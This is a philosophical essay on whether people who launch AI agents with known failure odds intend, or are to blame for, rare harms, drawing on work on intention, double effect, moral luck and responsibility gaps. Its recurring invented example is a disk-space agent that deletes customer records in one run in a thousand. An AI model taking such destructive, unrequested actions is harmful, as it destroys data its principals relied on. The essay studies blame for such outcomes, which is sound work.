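Computer scientists have tried to turn odds into evidence about aims. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to tell whether a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian was acting *towards* the collision. They start from a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads from one situation to another. A policy is a rule that says which action the car takes in every situation. Using probabilistic model checking, a technique for computing exact probabilities in such models, they find the chance of a collision under the car's own policy (P) and the lowest and highest chances that any relevant policy could achieve (P_min and P_max). The intention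 quotient is

(P - P_min) / (P_max - P_min)

Suppose that in some situation the safest policy has a 5 percent chance of a collision, the most dangerous has an 85 percent chance, and the car's own has a 75 percent chance. The quotient is (0.75 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 0.875, so the car was behaving almost as though it were trying to cause a collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the denominator, 0.80 here, the scope of agency. When it is small, the car could do little to affect the outcome, and we can learn very little from the quotient. When it is zero, the quotient is undefined. To judge a whole drive, they average the quotients from each situation, giving more weight to those in which the car had more influence.

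When the measure is applied to people, the disagreement about Mike depends on whether he can decline to throw the dice. If he has to throw them, every policy gives him the same 97 percent chance of winning, so the scope is zero and there is no quotient. If he may decline, his lowest chance of winning is zero and his quotient is 1. The same applies to Gert's device. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the analyst exclude unrealistic policies, such as a car crawling along an empty road, but someone has to decide what counts as unrealistic.

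The measure works less well for the manager and the ill-wisher. If each can only launch the agent once or leave it alone, both have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.001, which is too little evidence for a conclusion about either. If the manager instead runs the agent every night for a year on ten servers, she has a 97 percent chance of losing customer records at some point. When her only alternatives are to run it less often or not at all, her quotient is still 1, but her scope is 0.97. Someone applying the method mechanically would count this as evidence that she meant to lose the records.

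When the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues test the same policy in similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier. The manager's case needs a similar test, even though her numbers look clear. If she is offered a script that frees the same space with no risk to customer data, she will switch to it, while the ill-wisher will keep launching the agent. Their responses to the safer alternative show a difference in aims that a single success rate can't capture.

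In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) propose a related measure of responsibility that does not concern aims. They take the chance of the result under the chosen strategy and subtract the lowest achievable chance. If turning left makes a driver certain to be late and turning right carries a 20 percent chance of lateness, a driver who turns left can be responsible for at most 0.8. A single launch of the disk-space agent scores only 0.001 for the loss of the records, whoever launches it.

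### Telling skill from luck

The most serious objection to Shepherd's view is that a success rate alone doesn't distinguish a skilled person from a lucky one. Shepherd and Carter credited the batter Albert Pujols, who succeeded 36 percent of the time, with getting many of his hits intentionally. Someone who calls heads and tosses a coin succeeds 50 percent of the time, but hardly anyone would say they got heads on purpose. If Pujols's rate gives him enough control, it is hard to see why the coin-tosser's higher rate doesn't.

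Shepherd could reply that control is always relative to a goal, so we should look at more than one goal. Pujols can try to hit the ball to the left or to the right, and his results will change to some extent. The coin-tosser has a 50 percent chance of success whatever they call, and so does everyone else. This difference explains why we call only Pujols skilled, but it is a difference in where the success comes from, which is what Mele and Moser said mattered.

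The choice of cases raises a similar problem. Suppose the ill-wisher's one launch deletes the records. He succeeds in every case if they all use the seed from that run under identical conditions, but in only one in a thousand if the seed varies. Varying the seed is surely right for someone who didn't know it, and keeping it fixed is right for someone who chose it because he knew what it would do. So what a person knows helps determine how much control they have. Shepherd gives evidence only an indirect role, arguing that bad evidence leads to bad plans, but here it seems to need a larger one.

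Shepherd also does not say how much control is "sufficient". Cano Córdoba and colleagues use two adjustable thresholds and draw no conclusion about cases that fall between them, but the mathematics does not determine where to set them. A reasonable compromise would accept a high success rate by itself and require skill when the rate is low. Pujols would then pass, but the coin-tosser would not. The manager would pass at 93 percent without any special expertise, but so would Mike. The ill-wisher would fail with one launch and pass with several thousand, though no particular run would change the result from fail to pass.

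## The view that people intend the range of results, not the single one

A person who launches an agent chooses to start a process with many possible results, but doesn't choose which one happens. So perhaps their intention covers the whole range, and it is a mistake to ask about the single result. In an October 2026 article in PNAS, Hilbert builds an account of responsibility for AI on this idea.

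### Layers of human choice

Hilbert divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers and finds deliberate human decisions in each. Someone chooses the objective, the mathematical statement of what training rewards or penalises. The developer then selects the training data and uses people's judgements of the model's answers to shape its behaviour. A deployer, often a different company, decides who can use the system, for what, and with which safeguards. The user writes a prompt. In the last layer, aftercare, people watch for harm and step in when it appears.

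Even systems that learn without labelled examples have an objective that somebody chose. Hilbert concludes that the chain of human intention weakens with each layer but never breaks. It would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that did not derive from any human input, and he says no such system exists.

Hilbert argues that randomness by design "does not defeat culpability but simply shifts it" from the particular output to the choice of distribution. He would judge the designers by what they knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results, whether they could reasonably have built something safer, and whether they warned anyone. He grades their fault on a scale familiar from criminal law, which runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness (consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk) down to negligence.

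### Five equal rolls

Hilbert explains the idea with dice, and says a language model is in effect a die with astronomically many sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, which Hilbert calls purpose-level intent. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the distribution but no particular roll, so any fault for a harmful roll ranks below purpose. If a die causes damage only when the same number comes up five times in a row, Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might be enough to move responsibility from the maker to the user.

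Hilbert puts the chance of the harmful streak at 0.01 percent, but it is about 0.08 percent. A streak of any number counts, so the first roll can be anything and only the next four have to match it, which gives a chance of (1/6)^4, or 1 in 1,296. Hilbert's figure is roughly right for a streak of one particular number, such as five sixes, where the chance is (1/6)^5, or 1 in 7,776. If a million buyers rolled five times each, about 770 of them would get a streak, while a maker relying on Hilbert's figure would expect 100. Buyers who kept rolling would get their first streak after 1,555 rolls on average.

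The slip doesn't affect the logic, but it shows how demanding Hilbert's standard is. Hilbert judges makers by what they should have known about rare results, which are easy to misjudge even with an ordinary die.

The one-sided die has a different problem. Its maker knows how it will land, which is the second rung of Hilbert's ladder. But purpose requires more than knowledge, and the maker may not care how the die lands.

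### Can anyone intend a range?

In the dice passage, Hilbert stops short of saying that the maker intends the streak. Elsewhere he describes the output of an AI system as a composite of "layered human intents", which suggests that the people who chose the distribution partly intended whatever came out of it.

People can intend a range of results. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), illustrated this with Sir Walter Tyrrel, who fatally wounded King William II of England on a stag hunt. In one of Bentham's variations, Tyrrel means to shoot the king in the leg or the hand or both, "as it might happen", which Bentham calls an indiscriminate intention. A saboteur has the same kind of intention when telling an agent to damage a company in any way it can. The agent's randomness doesn't excuse the saboteur, who left the choice open on purpose.

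The manager in the disk-space example has no such attitude to her range of results. Bentham counts a result as directly intentional only if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act. The manager acted to free up space, and the prospect of losing customer records did not help move her. Bentham calls a result obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and thought it likely but did not act to bring it about. In his example, Tyrrel shoots at a stag even though he sees that he is just as likely to kill the king.

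By Bentham's definitions, the manager didn't intend the result even obliquely, since a chance of one in a thousand isn't "likely". But the result wasn't altogether unintentional either, because Bentham describes the king's death that way only if Tyrrel never thought of it or saw no danger of it. The manager saw a danger and thought it remote, and Bentham has no name for that case.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's "principle of the diffusiveness of intention", which Duff discusses in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, would give Hilbert more support. Chisholm concludes that if a rational person intends to bring about one thing and believes that doing so will also bring about another, they intend the pair. A hunter who knows that killing the stag will also kill the king intends "the death of the stag and the death of the king", though he doesn't intend the king's death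 by itself.

The manager believes that launching the agent will bring about an attempt to free the space together with a one-in-a-thousand risk to the records. By Chisholm's principle, she intends the attempt and the risk together. But she doesn't believe that she will lose the records, only that they will be at risk, so the principle gives no reason to say that she intends to lose them.

Duff thinks even the pair includes too much, because "and" suggests that the person acts for the sake of both. He would instead say that she intends to free the space "despite" the risk.

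Duff holds that when a harm is merely possible, the person creates the risk intentionally, but the harm's occurrence lies outside their intention. This seems right, and it means that someone who intends a distribution of results at most intentionally creates the risk of its worst ones. One could still object that a distribution is inseparable from its worst results. A man who blows up an airliner in mid-air for the insurance on its cargo can hardly say that he aimed at the aircraft and not at the passengers. Duff agrees about the airliner, and suggests, with some hesitation, that two effects are inseparable if the intended one can't occur without the other. By that standard, the manager can't separate her agent from its one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the records, but she can easily separate it from the deletion, which doesn't happen in 999 runs out of 1,000.

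### Choosing a cost without intending it

In 1987, Michael Bratman offered a reason why choice and intention can differ in this way. As Rozeboom (2015) explains in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Bratman thought that a sensible person weighs each option with all its foreseen drawbacks, and so chooses a whole scenario, side effects included. They can then intend only part of that scenario, because an intention has to guide later thought and action. The manager will try something else if the disk is still full in the morning, but she won't look for another way to delete the customer records if they are still there.

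Rozeboom accepts the conclusion but not all of Bratman's reasoning. Bratman relied on personal policies, such as never harming customers, to keep side effects out of an intention. Rozeboom objects that someone with no relevant policy would then have no reason not to intend the entire scenario, yet people normally foresee side effects without intending them, whether or not they have such a policy. He proposes instead that anyone weighing an option already provisionally intends to take it for some end. That intention need not include the option's drawbacks, even though the final decision covers them.

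Rozeboom also thinks that people can fail to decide about bad consequences they plainly see. For example, a father has to choose between a job interview and picking up his child from school. He chooses the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. In Rozeboom's view, the father hasn't fully settled what to do. A company that releases an agent and treats its failure rate only as a forecast is in much the same position.

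This supports most of Hilbert's case. Someone who knowingly chooses a distribution has accepted its rare bad results and can't disown them when they occur. But they can accept those results without aiming at them.

Hilbert also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in "War and Murder" that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. Her point doesn't support his argument, because losing the records is not part of how the manager gets her space. Duff lists the essay among the works that oppose counting foreseen side effects as intended.

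The distinction matters in ethics because of the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. The entry traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they do not intend the death.

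The ill-wisher is a poor test of this doctrine because his end is bad as well. A better comparison is with a second hypothetical manager who also wants only free space. The customer records are the largest files on the server, so she tells the agent to delete some of them. The loss of those records is her means of freeing space. Under the doctrine, she may therefore have acted wrongly even where a manager who accepted an equal loss as a side effect would not have.

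Philosophers disagree about whether the means itself explains what she did wrong. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci considers the standard pair of a terror bomber, who kills children as a means to victory, and a strategic bomber, who foresees the same deaths as a side effect of hitting a military target. Di Nucci suggests that if both have the same beliefs about what their bombs will achieve, the terror bomber's choice to kill the children is unwarranted, and that this may explain the moral difference by itself. Similarly, perhaps the second manager did wrong because she picked the records when deleting the old logs would have been enough.

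### The counterfactual test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for distinguishing the results someone aims at from those they only foresee. It was devised for AI systems but works equally well for people. Someone who takes an action intends a result if another action would become just as good for them once it was guaranteed to bring about the same result.

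In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

We can apply the test to the two principals using invented values. Suppose the manager gains 100 points if the agent frees space and loses 10,000 if it deletes the records. The ill-wisher gains 10,000 points if the records are deleted and loses 1 if the company gets its space. For simplicity, count only the 930 runs in 1,000 that go as planned and the one that deletes the records. Launching the agent is then worth an average of 0.93 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 83 points to the manager and 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.93 × 1 = 9.07 points to the ill-wisher.

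The alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to both. The test improves this alternative by adding one result at a time, in exactly the runs where launching the agent would have produced it:

| Average value to | Launching the agent | Doing nothing, but the space is freed anyway | Doing nothing, but the records are lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| the manager | 83 | 93 | −10 |
| the ill-wisher | 9.07 | −0.93 | 10 |

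If the free space were guaranteed, the manager would do better by doing nothing, so she aims at freeing space. If the loss of the records were guaranteed, she would still have no reason to avoid using the agent, so she does not aim at that loss. These results are reversed for the ill-wisher, who aims at losing the records. The test therefore distinguishes the two people even though they chose the same action with the same outcome distribution.

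People often act for several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues extend the test to sets of results. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and none of these benefits alone would have been enough. If she were guaranteed all three without giving, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's newsletter mailing list, but this plays no part in her decision, so she doesn't intend it.

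The ill-wisher's long odds don't change the verdict. Following a list of requirements by the researcher Hal Ashton, Ward and colleagues accept that people can intend a result with any chance above zero, since otherwise anyone could attempt unlikely crimes freely. They exclude luck only where the result doesn't depend on what the person did. For example, suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine happens to head into a minefield anyway, the spy hasn't intentionally caused that. In the run that deletes the records, the deletion does depend on the ill-wisher's launch, so by this definition he intentionally causes it. Mele and Moser would still object that he had no control over whether his launch would work.

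### Near-certain harm at scale

The counterfactual test may seem too generous because it implies that Bob doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, even though he is sure that he will. Being certain of a harm doesn't make it an aim, so companies that run agents on a large scale can be almost certain of harm without intending it.

If customers run the disk-space agent 10,000 times, each time on a fresh copy of a server, the chance that at least one run deletes customer records is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent. The average number of such runs is ten, and the actual number will very probably be between 4 and 17.

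This doesn't mean the developer intends any of those deletions. If the records were sure to disappear anyway, the developer would be no more willing to abandon the product. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery and will certainly die without it. The surgeon's only aim is to save the patient, even though the patient is likely to die.

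The developer would have a much weaker defence if it went further and said that it takes only a small chance with each customer. A sweet maker, for example, might know that ten sweets in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated, and sell the batch anyway to avoid the cost of throwing it away. Each buyer of a single sweet has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling ill. The maker doesn't want anyone to fall ill and doesn't know who will, but surely has to answer for making about ten people ill.

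Duff distinguishes what people *intend* from what they *bring about intentionally*, which also includes side effects that they are practically certain of and that count as reasons against acting. His example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. If Barrett had been certain that people would die, he would have killed them intentionally without intending their deaths. Duff holds that Barrett would then have to justify or excuse the killings, but leaves open whether he could.

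On this account, a developer that expects ten deletions brings about some losses intentionally, but of any particular loss it has only created the risk. It may have a justification that the sweet maker lacks. The other 9,990 runs may do a lot of good, and nobody can pick out the bad runs in advance. Carmakers and hospitals can also predict that some people will come to harm, and we ask them to show that the harm is worth accepting and that they have kept it low. It would be absurd to say that they aim at it. (Whether such statistical knowledge could meet a legal test of intent is a separate matter.)

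The verdict depends on sales, which is slightly uncomfortable. The developer's reasonable expectations change with the number of runs, even though the design stays the same. Over 100 runs, a deletion is possible. Over 1,000, it is more likely than not, and Duff leaves room for argument about whether foreseeing a *probable* harm is enough. Over 10,000, it is practically certain.

To be nearly certain of harm, a developer also has to know more than the average risk per run. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new version of the agent has a flaw that makes it delete records in 1 percent of runs, and that otherwise it never deletes any. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of deletions in 10,000 runs is still ten. But the chance of at least one deletion is now only about 10 percent, because either every run has the flaw or none does. The developer is risking one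 large accident, but can't yet be sure that any harm will occur.

### Developer, deployer and user

In the simpler case, each run carries its own risk of 1 in 1,000. The developer's release leads to all 10,000 runs and is almost certain to lead to a loss. A deployer whose staff account for 200 of those runs has an 18 percent chance of a loss, and a user who launches the agent once has a 0.1 percent chance. None of them aims at a loss, but only the developer can be practically certain that its own decision will contribute to one.

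The developer can't avoid this by treating every sale as a separate decision. Each sale would carry only a small risk, but the developer would still know roughly how many losses to expect in total. A user might know the total too, if the developer published it, but could prevent only a thousandth of a loss, on average, by not using the agent.

What each of them can change also matters. The developer can retrain the model, while the deployer can stop the agent from opening the customer folder, which may remove most of the danger without retraining. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot that fails to flag a prompt about a school shooting followed by searches for a particular school's map and local gun shops. He places more responsibility on the designer who cut the chatbot's memory between turns and deployed it without safeguards than on the developer of the underlying model.

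His proposal about warnings looks less convincing when many people use the agent. A warning lets users decide whether to take the risk, and those who go ahead have accepted it. But if 10,000 users read the warning and run the agent as before, about ten of them will still lose their records, and the developer still knows this. The warning reduces the developer's responsibility only to the extent that users can act on it, such as by making a backup.

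Users sometimes know more than anyone else about their own case. If the manager has heard that a colleague keeps customer records in a folder labelled "old logs", the average of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies to her run. The developer may have data on millions of runs and still not know what is in that folder.

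## Whether a bad result makes the principal more to blame, or leaves no one to blame

In an extension of the invented example, two managers at different companies give the disk-space agent the same instruction. Their servers are alike, and they have run the same tests and know the same odds. The first manager's agent deletes old logs, but the second's deletes customer records, which happens in one run in a thousand. Both women had the same aim and knowingly took the same risk. Because only the second manager's customers lost something, many people would at first blame her more.

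Philosophers call luck in how things turn out "resultant luck". If such luck can make one person more blameworthy than another, there is resultant moral luck.

### The control principle and its difficulties

According to the control principle, we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds a corollary that two people don't deserve different assessments if they otherwise differ only in ways beyond their control. Suppose two drivers take every precaution, but one hits and kills a dog that runs in front of the car. We are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other. By the same reasoning, the two managers deserve the same assessment, since neither could influence the draw.

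In the 1970s, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams pointed out that everyday judgement often ignores this principle. We blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped as the bullet arrived. Judging only intentions doesn't help much, because luck affects those too. In Nagel's example, a man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his firm had sent him to Argentina in 1929. A manager may be careful only because her first boss was. Nagel thought that if we set aside everything that depends on luck, the area left for moral judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point".

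Robert Hartman argues that luck in results can affect how blameworthy someone is, because luck in circumstances can. Three people each plan a murder and have one chance to shoot. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman claims that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. The difference between Off-Target and Bulls-Eye is similar, so he concludes that Bulls-Eye is the most blameworthy of the three.

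We could tell the same story about three ill-wishers. One loses his internet connection as he presses the key to launch the agent, one launches it but it only tidies the server, and one gets the deletion he wanted. It is hard to see why the failed connection should make the first man any less to blame than the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics say the same of Sneezy. Circumstances seem to matter more in the case of the collaborator, but his counterpart in Argentina never formed a wicked plan, so that case is a poor parallel to a shot that misses.

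Michael Otsuka's defence of moral luck fits AI agents better. He borrows a distinction between brute luck, which happens to people, and option luck, which follows from a risk they chose to take. For Otsuka, a person is blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether. But if they freely take a wrongful risk and it turns out badly, they can be more to blame than someone who took the same risk and caused no harm.

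On his view, whether the loss of the records adds to the second manager's blame depends on whether the two managers took reasonable care. If both restricted the agent's access as far as they reasonably could, and the remaining risk was worth taking, the loss doesn't make the second manager blameworthy. If both could have blocked access to the customer folder in a minute and didn't bother, both are to blame, and the second is more so. The dispute about resultant moral luck is mainly about the careless pair.

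The careful manager who loses the records will still feel worse than the one who doesn't. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which includes the thought that it would have been much better if *he* had acted otherwise. He may want to make amends in a way that a bystander would not. Similarly, we would think less of a manager who told her customers that one run in a thousand goes wrong this way and did nothing more.

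Michael Moore takes our reactions as evidence for moral luck. We feel more guilt and resentment when harm occurs, and he thinks the best explanation is that the person who caused it is more blameworthy. Williams's driver is a problem for this argument because he has a special relation to the child's death and reason to feel terrible, yet he isn't to blame. Strong feelings about a result may therefore come from having caused it rather than from being at fault.

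### Responsible for more, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman offers a way to accept part of the ordinary reaction without accepting moral luck. He distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility, which is what they are responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy they are. The second careless manager is responsible for the loss of the records, and the first isn't. But they are blameworthy to the same degree. The difference in scope explains why only the second has to telephone her customers. (Whether she should also have to pay is a further question, which Tony Honoré and Jeremy Waldron have discussed in work on luck in tort law.)

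Zimmerman takes the idea much further. Suppose Georg would freely have killed Henrik for insulting him, but Georg is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as blameworthy as a man who did kill, even though Georg is not responsible for anything. By that standard, which few people will want to accept, a manager whose company never bought the agent is as blameworthy as the careless pair if she would have been equally careless with it.

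Hartman and Moore argue that people who discount some kinds of luck but not others have no principled place to draw the line. But one reasonable place is the moment when the person finishes acting. Both careless managers made the same bad choice, and once they had launched the agent, the random draw could not change what they had done or what they were like. The manager without an agent never made that choice.

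David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, who set out a case against moral luck in 2007, also insist that the dispute concerns blameworthiness itself, not every attitude or penalty that goes with it. In later work, Enoch compares moral assessment with judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge from the odds at the time whether the coach chose sensibly, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that we can judge moral choices the same way, and that we have reason to care about such judgements because a good choice predicts future behaviour better than a good result does.

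We can apply this more exactly to a principal than to a coach, because a company can restore a copy of a server and repeat an instruction as often as it likes, while nobody can replay the end of a basketball game.

Results still matter as evidence when we don't know how careful someone was. Suppose half of all managers restrict the agent properly and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing records, while the other half don't and have a 19 in 10,000 chance. The average is 1 in 1,000, as before. If all we know about a manager is that her agent deleted customer records, there is a 95 percent chance that she was careless. If all we know is that her run went well, the chance is still about 50 percent.

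This explains much of the suspicion of unlucky people, and some of that suspicion is justified. But it gives us no reason to blame one of our two managers more than the other, because we already know they took the same care. In practice, an employer can often find out how much care a manager took by reading the instruction and checking which folders the agent could open.

### Lewis's penal lottery

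If successful and failed crimes are equally blameworthy, it is puzzling that the law punishes the successful ones more heavily. David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice. Dee hits and gets the maximum penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence.

Lewis rejects several explanations for punishing success more than failure. We can't deter success separately from attempts, because nobody makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence that a criminal tried hard, but it is very unreliable, and a court usually has better evidence. Another explanation is that a man who has failed once needs a reason not to try again. Lewis answers that the law could punish two attempts more than one. That answer suits AI agents, because someone who wishes harm can easily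 relaunch one, and each launch would count as another attempt.

Lewis then builds up a defence of current practice in six steps:

1. Everyone who tries to kill, successfully or not, faces a lottery with death for the losers. The odds match the risk they imposed, so someone who gave his victim an 80 percent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
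3. The official announces the result immediately.
4. Winners go to prison for a short time, so that people still take the trial seriously.
5. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws. If the stand-in victim dies, the offender loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

Lewis sees no significant difference in justice between any step and the next, and the last step is what we do now. On this account, Dee isn't guiltier than Dum. Dee lost a lottery that both men faced as punishment for the same wrong.

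Lewis doesn't think this shows that the practice is just. We often accept a lottery as equal treatment when we can't divide a burden, but under this one some people die and others who are equally guilty go free. He finds that the lottery's defenders have the stronger argument, yet he suspects that the practice is not just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not".

When the offender uses an AI agent, the lottery is literal. Re-enactment is also easy, because a court could restore a copy of the server and launch the agent again with the same words, without any stand-in having to die. This removes one of the main practical reasons for moving from the fifth step to the sixth.

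Suppose a court convicts two ill-wishers, one whose launch deleted the records and one whose launch didn't. The court then launches the agent again for each man to decide his sentence. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the heavy sentence, so both will almost certainly get the light one, including the man who destroyed the records. Very occasionally, someone whose original launch did no harm will get the heavy sentence.

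If Lewis is right about the steps, this procedure is exactly as just as present practice. I doubt many supporters of present practice would accept it, which suggests they want the heavier sentence to be a response to the harm the victim suffered.

The court would also have to decide whether to reuse the original seed, which would repeat the original result. Lewis sees an advantage in re-enactment because nobody has to choose between the objective chance of harm and the chance that the offender could reasonably have believed in, but with an agent the court would have to choose. A fresh seed seems fairer to an ill-wisher who didn't know the original one.

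None of this applies to the careful manager, because Lewis's lottery is only for people who put others at risk "knowingly and wrongfully". If she was reasonable to use the agent, she shouldn't face a lottery.

### What people say when they compare

Philosophers have often assumed that most people would blame the second manager more. Kneer and Machery tested this in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filled bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him.

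In the first experiment, 196 people in the United States each read one version. Those who read about the drowning judged the mother more blameworthy and thought she deserved more punishment. The effect on punishment (0.79 standard deviations) was about twice the effect on blame (0.39).

Another 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers. This time, most people's judgements of blame didn't depend on the outcome. In another comparison, 320 people judged two toymakers who used paint without testing it, although the supplier had had problems with lead before. One toymaker's paint was safe, while the other's killed three children. Again, most people's judgements of blame didn't depend on the outcome.

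| Share of people who judged the lucky and unlucky person alike | Mothers | Toymakers |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 87% | 83% |
| How much punishment the person deserved | 64% | 55% |

A further experiment with 566 people helps explain why readers of a single story are harsher after a bad result. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, against 47 percent among those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have expected an accident, though they didn't think she had known more about the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute these differences to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once it has happened.

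If they are right, a published failure rate should make people fairer to the second manager, because nobody would have to guess how likely the deletion was. The experiments didn't test this, since they left readers to estimate the risk. They also used only two storylines, and when people saw both versions, the bad one came first. A survey also can't settle who is blameworthy. But the results weaken Moore's appeal to ordinary reactions, because most people seem to assign equal blame when they see the cases together.

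The results on punishment are less clear, because 36 percent of people in one comparison and 45 percent in the other still wanted different punishments. Enoch and Marmor restrict their claim to blameworthiness, which helps here because people may have reasons to punish the unlucky more, such as deterrence, that have nothing to do with who is more at fault.

Employers are usually in the position of the people who read one story, because they see the deletion and then ask who launched the agent. If 1,000 equally careless managers each run the agent once, we should expect about one deletion. An employer who reprimands only the manager whose agent caused it ignores the 999 others who made the same mistake. Reviewing a random sample of successful runs would be fairer and would probably prevent more harm.

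### Machines that nobody can predict

In all these cases, somebody could at least judge the launch. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that some machines cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias starts from the claim that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. Normally, a machine's manual gives its operator that control by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. But a machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so the manual no longer describes it. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer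 nor the people using the lift could have predicted this.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends the argument to AI agents, which their users, deployers and developers can't fully control. Unlike the lift, the disk-space agent needn't learn anything between runs. But nobody can predict which run will delete the records, so the manager might make the same excuse as the lift's manufacturer.

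But she knows the odds. Matthias considers statistical knowledge only in a footnote, where he says that 97 percent of lifts working almost perfectly "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine", and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. Requiring a guarantee asks too much, since we hold surgeons responsible for deciding to operate at known odds even though they can't guarantee that the patient will survive. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. If so, people can be responsible for releasing a machine even if they can't predict what it will do on a given day.

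Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Someone may have to compensate the executive even if nobody is to blame. In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Replies to the responsibility gap when the odds were known

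The simplest reply is that the principal is to blame for the earlier decision to use the machine. A drunk driver may have had no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but they could have chosen not to drive when they picked up the keys. The reply is stronger when the principal knew the odds, because she can't say that she had no idea what might happen. The careless managers are to blame for launching the agent without closing off the customer folder.

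In the careful manager's case, tracing leads back to a reasonable decision, so it gives no grounds for blame. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that this is not a responsibility gap. They say that some harms are blameless, and that where blame is appropriate, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think we should worry instead about a *control gap*, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

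When we know the odds, we can measure much of that excess. Suppose closing off the customer folder has no drawbacks and cuts the risk of deletion from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100,000. Running the agent nightly on ten servers for a year would then cause about 0.04 deletions on average instead of 3.65. Someone should have prevented the extra deletions, and the next question is who could have.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The distinction is useful in thinking about AI agents because a published failure rate can help people work out who should have acted, but it doesn't give anyone the power to act. For example, a user who can't change an agent's access to a folder is no better able to protect the folder after reading the failure rate.

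Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why such gaps would be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That may be right about the words, but it leaves open what is missing when a careful manager's agent deletes the records. If she took a justified risk and the customers receive compensation, no wrongdoer has escaped blame, but the customers may still want somebody to explain what happened and why.

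Maximilian Kiener addresses that want in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, which asks whether people can take responsibility for harm by AI simply by saying that they do, much as they can give permission by consenting. He defends a limited version of this idea, in which they make themselves answerable for the harm without becoming guilty of it. People can do this without knowing the odds of harm, but a developer that promises to answer for every deletion should know whether to expect ten or ten thousand, or it may be unable to keep its promise. A careless manager is to blame whether or not she takes responsibility in this way.

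In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) now defend a stronger claim, that a principal must answer for harms her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and hasn't volunteered to answer for them. In their example, a research leader's agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nothing earlier had suggested. She owes an explanation, but she isn't to blame if she can justify or excuse what she did.

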